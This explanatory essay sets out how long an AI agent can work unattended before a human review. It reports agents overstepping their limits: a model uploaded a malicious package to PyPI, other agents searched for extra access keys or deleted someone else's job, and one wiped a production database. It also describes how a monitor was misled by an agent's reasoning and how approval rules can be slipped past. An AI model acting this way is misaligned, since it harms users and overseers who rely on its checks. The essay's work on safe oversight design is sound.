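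Even complete logs don't guarantee detection. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later gave the session to a monitor designed to review finished work, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Claude's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

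In the same incident, PyPI's own security systems removed the program in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. A daily review by Anthropic would have come too late to prevent any of those installations.

Anthropic also tested whether the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped the first three incidents. The check would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that the check would have caught two of the three incidents. The 7% figure may be low because the check is instructed not to block hacking exercises that the user intends. Testing the internet connection before starting would have been a much simpler precaution. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

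### Comparing the incidents

The OpenAI case appears twice in the table, once for each starting point. For Anthropic, the time to harm is an upper limit, because the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work and the harm came before they ended.

| Incident | Time to harm | Time to detect | Time to respond | What decided the outcome | What might have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
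| PocketOS | Probably minutes | Not published, probably short | Over 30 hours | Time to harm | Pre-execution check or narrower permissions |
| OpenAI, from 26 May | 45 days | Probably days | About 54 days | Time to respond | Later review with authority to stop |
| OpenAI, from 8 July | 3 days 5 hours | 11 days 12 hours | 5 h 34 min | Time to detect | Automatic pre-execution check, live watching or daily review |
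| Anthropic, April | Up to 34 hours | About 3 months or more | Run already over | Time to detect | Checking the connection first, or live monitoring |
| Anthropic, January | Up to 34 hours | About 7 months | Run already over | Time to detect | Checking the connection first, or live monitoring |

The last column is partly guesswork, since nobody can rerun these events under a different oversight regime. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so their times are weak evidence about an agent that updates prices or answers emails.

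### What incident records leave out

These cases are known because they were dramatic or because a company searched for them. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost data through the same programming interface. The customer reported it in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, where a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It isn't clear whether an agent was responsible. By contrast, the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds and was followed by an agent's written "confession", made international news.

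Anthropic's four incidents might never have been reported if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had no other reason to search its logs then. Other companies may have similar incidents in logs that nobody has searched.

The three cases also include no slow, ordinary business errors, such as the checkout bug that overcharges a foreign customer once a month. Later review ought to work best for these errors, but a company that finds one can fix it and refund the customers, and has little reason to publish when it started and when it was found.

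The records also leave out mistakes that somebody caught in time. Every row in the table has a negative margin because a mistake with a positive margin rarely becomes an incident. Counting only recorded incidents would therefore make every oversight regime look like a failure. Anthropic's first search is unusual because the total number of runs is known. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to Anthropic's hacking tests and excludes the January run.

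Most of the details come from companies with a reputation to protect, and their accounts can change. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the lost database, while Railway attributed the loss more to the agent and the broad access key.

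Public databases can preserve an early version of events. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated record dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Anyone using such records to estimate how often deletions are permanent would wrongly count this one as permanent.

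## Which tasks can be left unattended

The three-band rule assigns an oversight regime to each action, but people usually hand an agent a whole task, which may take hundreds of actions that nobody listed beforehand. A task can run unattended if it meets four conditions:

- The fastest credible harm comes after somebody has reviewed the work and repaired any mistake.
- The review can reveal the mistakes the agent is likely to make.
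- The agent cannot reach any other action that would do harm sooner.
- The losses that could build up before the review have a limit, and the owner can accept it.

The timing condition is again a positive margin, which the owner should calculate for the slowest review they expect, such as the one after a long weekend.

Extra time doesn't help if the reviewer sees a mistake and doesn't recognise it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists verifiability, along with criticality and reversibility, among the features of a task that matter for delegating it. A program can check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. Serious mistakes may also be harder to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues showed 73 experienced users scenarios in which agents failed. The failures participants rated most severe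 were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, so showing reviewers examples of past mistakes may help.

The limit on losses covers mistakes that are each too small to count as harm but add up. One mistaken $5 voucher doesn't matter much, but an agent that sends one every minute from 18:00 to 09:00 gives away $4,500. An agent can also waste money without affecting anyone else. Mittal and colleagues found that agents that kept running without making progress were among the failures users experienced most often. A spending cap limits this loss even if nobody notices it. A sample specification in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) requires a group of agents to stop after spending one dollar, running for three minutes or calling the language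 model 40 times.

### What the agent can reach

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on the delivery page. If the agent can edit only a draft, the worst it can do is spoil the draft. If it is logged in as the site's administrator, it can also email every customer or delete the product list. The task is harmless in both cases, but only the first agent is safe to leave unattended.

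Agents sometimes go beyond their assignments. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files and settings for other access keys. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", found the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also found a key with far more access than it needed.

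Luo and Leon-Garcia tested what happens when agents can see tools that they have no permission to use. They ran three simulated applications 25 times each in the normal way and 25 times with every tool visible to every agent:

| Application | Forbidden actions attempted, normal runs | Forbidden actions attempted, all tools visible |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 2 | 56 |
| Emergency response | 7 | 45 |
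| Supply chain | 7 | 86 |

The software blocked all of these actions because it checked permissions independently of the agents. The researchers were demonstrating a prototype, not measuring its security, and they used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, agents in the research assistant, which sounds like the safest of the three, attempted 56 forbidden actions. Hiding a tool makes an agent less likely to try it, but only removing the permission prevents the agent from using it.

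The owner therefore has to list the agent's logins and keys as well as its tools. This is hardest for agents that use a browser. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, a user may authorise work in one application while saved logins give the agent access to several others.

### Seven tasks

The table applies the conditions to seven common tasks. The times are rough estimates that assume the agent can do only what the task requires and somebody reviews its work at 09:00 every morning. Migrating a production database, the one a company's customers use, means changing its structure or moving its data.

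| Task | Fastest credible harm | Detection by pre-execution check | Detection by live watching | Detection by later review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Days, when a reader acts on it | Unlikely, as no single step looks risky | Within hours | Next morning | Unattended |
| Editing code on a separate branch | Days, when the code is released | Unlikely for most bugs | Minutes to hours | Next morning | Unattended |
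| Analysing data for next week's decision | About a week | Unlikely | Hours, or never | 1–2 days, with the original data | Unattended, with an independent check of the figures |
| Updating customer records overnight | Seconds to hours | Before the update, if the reviewer sees all the changes | Minutes | Next morning | Unattended only on a separate copy |
| Emailing customers | Seconds | Before sending | Minutes | Next morning | Unattended drafting, approval before sending |
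| Paying invoices | Seconds to a day | Before payment | Minutes | Next morning | Unattended preparation, approval before payment |
| Migrating a production database | Seconds | Before the change | Minutes | Next morning | Unattended rehearsal, then approval and live watching |

Customer records are a hard case because they look easy to restore. Suppose the shop's agent corrects 3,000 addresses between 22:00 and 02:00. The warehouse prints its shipping labels at 06:00, three hours before the review, and the account software emails each customer as soon as their address changes. Time to harm is four to eight hours for the parcels and a few seconds for the emails. Restoring the old addresses at 09:00 would not bring back the parcels or the emails.

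The agent can still work overnight if it writes the new addresses to a separate table and a person transfers them in the morning. A program can confirm that nothing except addresses changed, and the reviewer can check a random sample of 60 against the source. If 5% of the addresses are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only three of the 3,000 are wrong, the chance is 6%, so the shop must be able to accept a few lost parcels.

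The data analysis allows plenty of time, but its mistakes are hard to see. Suppose the shop will decide on Friday whether to stop selling to one country. The agent leaves out every order without a postcode, and most of those orders come from that country, so sales there look poor. Nothing in the graph suggests a mistake. Someone who reads only the finished analysis could miss this even with a month, but comparing the number of orders in it with the shop's accounts would reveal the missing orders in minutes. A second language model working from the same reduced data would probably miss the mistake too. If redoing the analysis takes a day, somebody has to make the comparison by Wednesday evening. The agent should also have no internet access, because it could leak the customers' data in seconds.

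Code on a separate branch doesn't affect the main program until somebody merges it, but it can do other damage before then. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a review at the merge is too late if the agent's tests have already called outside services or one of its commands has exposed a password. GitHub can also run automatic workflows, such as tests, on new code, and some of these workflows have access to passwords and keys. For changes by its Copilot cloud agent, GitHub holds the workflows until a person approves them. An administrator can turn this off, which could cut the time to harm from days to minutes. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then reach those passwords and keys or gain permission to change the project.

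### Stopping at the point of no return

Emailing customers, paying invoices and migrating a database are all unsafe to leave unattended from start to finish, but most of the work in each is harmless. The agent can do that part alone and stop for a check before the first step that nobody can easily undo.

An agent could spend the night matching 40 invoices to orders and preparing the payments, which a person then approves at 09:00. If three invoices don't match any order, the agent can keep working on the other 37. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that tracks which planned actions depend on one another, so that the agent can put one action on hold and continue with those that don't depend on it.

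A database migration may need a person's approval more than once. Suppose the shop wants to replace its customers' full names with separate first and last names. Doing this in one step would destroy the original names immediately. Instead, the agent can write the change overnight and test it on a copy of the database. In the morning, a person approves adding two new columns next to the old one and watches the website while the change runs. The old column stays for a month so that the shop can use it to correct wrongly split names, and deleting it requires another approval.

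The check also has to show the right information. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, the person should see the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers and any restrictions before an agent buys a plane ticket. A general question such as "shall I proceed?" may leave out important details.

Telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably stop it. Claude Code's automatic check respects a request such as "wait until I review before deploying", but Anthropic warns that the request can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. Written rules can also fail. A user can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code, but Anthropic notes that the rule misses the command if the agent puts an option between the two words.

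Permissions are a firmer barrier. The invoice agent could have a bank login that lets it prepare payments but not release them or change them after approval. GitHub sets similar limits on Copilot cloud agent, which can upload code to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own work. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either, so if the project requires approval, a second person has to review it.

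### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, for example, applies different checks to different actions within the same task. Claude Code can read and search files without review, since this changes nothing. It can also edit most files in the project folder, because Anthropic says people can examine these edits later through version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and actions that reach outside the project, first goes to a classifier that approves or blocks it. The classifier misses some dangerous actions.

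This largely matches the criterion. A bad edit usually does no harm until somebody runs or releases the code, so it can be reviewed any time before then, while a command or a message can do harm at once. By default, the classifier blocks production migrations and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. Claude may delete jobs it created earlier in the same session, provided it identifies them exactly.

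Auto mode also has sensible rules for doubtful cases. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action doesn't run. A user's permission has to name the specific danger. "You can force-push" is not enough to let Claude overwrite a project's history, but permission that names the branch may be. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a blocked action stays blocked during an unattended run, and Claude continues with other work.

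The match is weaker when Claude uploads code. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the classifier blocked direct uploads to a project's main branch. The current rules allow them, although the classifier still checks the content for problems such as exposed passwords and separately judges branches with names like "production". In many projects, code on the main branch waits for a later release, which leaves time for review. Other projects release every change to the main branch automatically, so a mistake could reach customers within minutes. The owner of such a project should have the server that stores the code refuse unreviewed changes, a protection that still applies in auto mode.

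Version control also protects only work that people have saved in it, so OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises them to save their changes before handing a project to its coding agent, Codex.

### Where other products draw the line

Codex decides mainly by location. It can edit files and run commands freely in its workspace, but by default it asks before changing files elsewhere or using the network. In auto-review mode, a second model answers these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

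| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the workspace boundary without review | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary with the reviewer's approval | 713 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 7 |

The boundary greatly reduces the number of reviews, but an action's location is only a rough guide to its time to harm. An agent could overwrite the only copy of a file without leaving the workspace, and the reviewer would never see it. OpenAI reduces this risk by recommending that Codex edit freely only in folders under version control and have read-only access elsewhere. Codex also can't write to the folder that holds the version history, so it can't easily destroy the copies needed to undo its edits.

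The boundary also stops many harmless actions, such as ordinary network requests. Some users respond by giving the agent too much freedom. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program outside the boundary. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

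Other products distinguish between actions that read data and actions that change it. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* separates read-only tools from "interactive" ones that create, update, delete, send or post something, and recommends manual approval for the latter. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* likewise says that, by default, actions that can change data require human approval. This rule is easy to understand, but it requires the same approval for creating a draft as for sending a payment. People then have to approve many changes that a later reviewer could easily reverse, which makes approval fatigue more likely. ChatGPT Work comes closer to asking only before actions that can't be undone. According to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*, it asks before actions such as submitting a form, making a purchase or changing settings.

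A product can also check the same action differently depending on how the agent performs it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asks before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this protection doesn't apply when Claude controls the mouse and keyboard, although the file is just as hard to recover. Connected tools that the user has set to "Always allow" also skip the automatic safety check unless their makers have marked them as destructive. An email tool destroys nothing, so its maker might not mark it, even though nobody can take back a sent message. Claude's browser extension lets users permanently allow actions on a whole website. For a shop's administration site, that could cover editing a draft page and emailing every customer.

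Anthropic advises people not to schedule Cowork tasks that send messages, make purchases or take other actions that are hard to undo, and to review the results after each run. This advice follows the criterion more closely than these settings do, but it is stricter about purchases. Under the criterion, an agent with a spending limit could place orders overnight if the shop allows free cancellation for two days and somebody reviews the orders every morning.

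### When to reconsider a verdict

A new tool can make a safe task unsafe. If the data analysis agent is given email access so it can send the owner its graphs, it can also send customer data to strangers. The owner should review whether the task can still be left unattended whenever the agent gets another tool, login or connected service. *When Agents Act Unwatched* uses the term "autonomy creep" for permissions that grow through default settings and remembered approvals, and suggests giving permissions an expiry date.

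Running agents faster or in parallel increases the loss that can build up before a review. Four agents that each send a $5 voucher every minute could give away $18,000 overnight, compared with $4,500 for one agent. The shop needs one combined limit, since four separate limits would still allow four times the loss.

Longer review queues matter most when work takes effect without approval. If a change to a shop's website goes live after 48 hours unless a reviewer rejects it, a one-day queue leaves the reviewer a day to spare, but with a three-day queue every change goes live before anyone reads it. Where changes wait for approval, people may approve them too quickly to clear a long queue.

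Tasks can also become more ambitious without anyone reconsidering the oversight. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps. An owner who has successfully left an agent to fix single bugs should therefore reassess the oversight before asking the agent to rebuild the whole checkout.

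Software updates can also change which tasks can be left unattended, as the new rule for uploads in auto mode did. Users can also lose a safeguard when a company withdraws a product. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain websites, but the company has since withdrawn the agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work. Anyone who relied on watch mode has to check what the replacement does on those sites.

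A change can also make it safe to remove a check. If the warehouse printed its labels at 11:00 and the account software held its emails until then, the shop would have two hours after the morning review to correct any wrong addresses. The agent could then update the real customer records overnight, as long as nothing else used them before 11:00.
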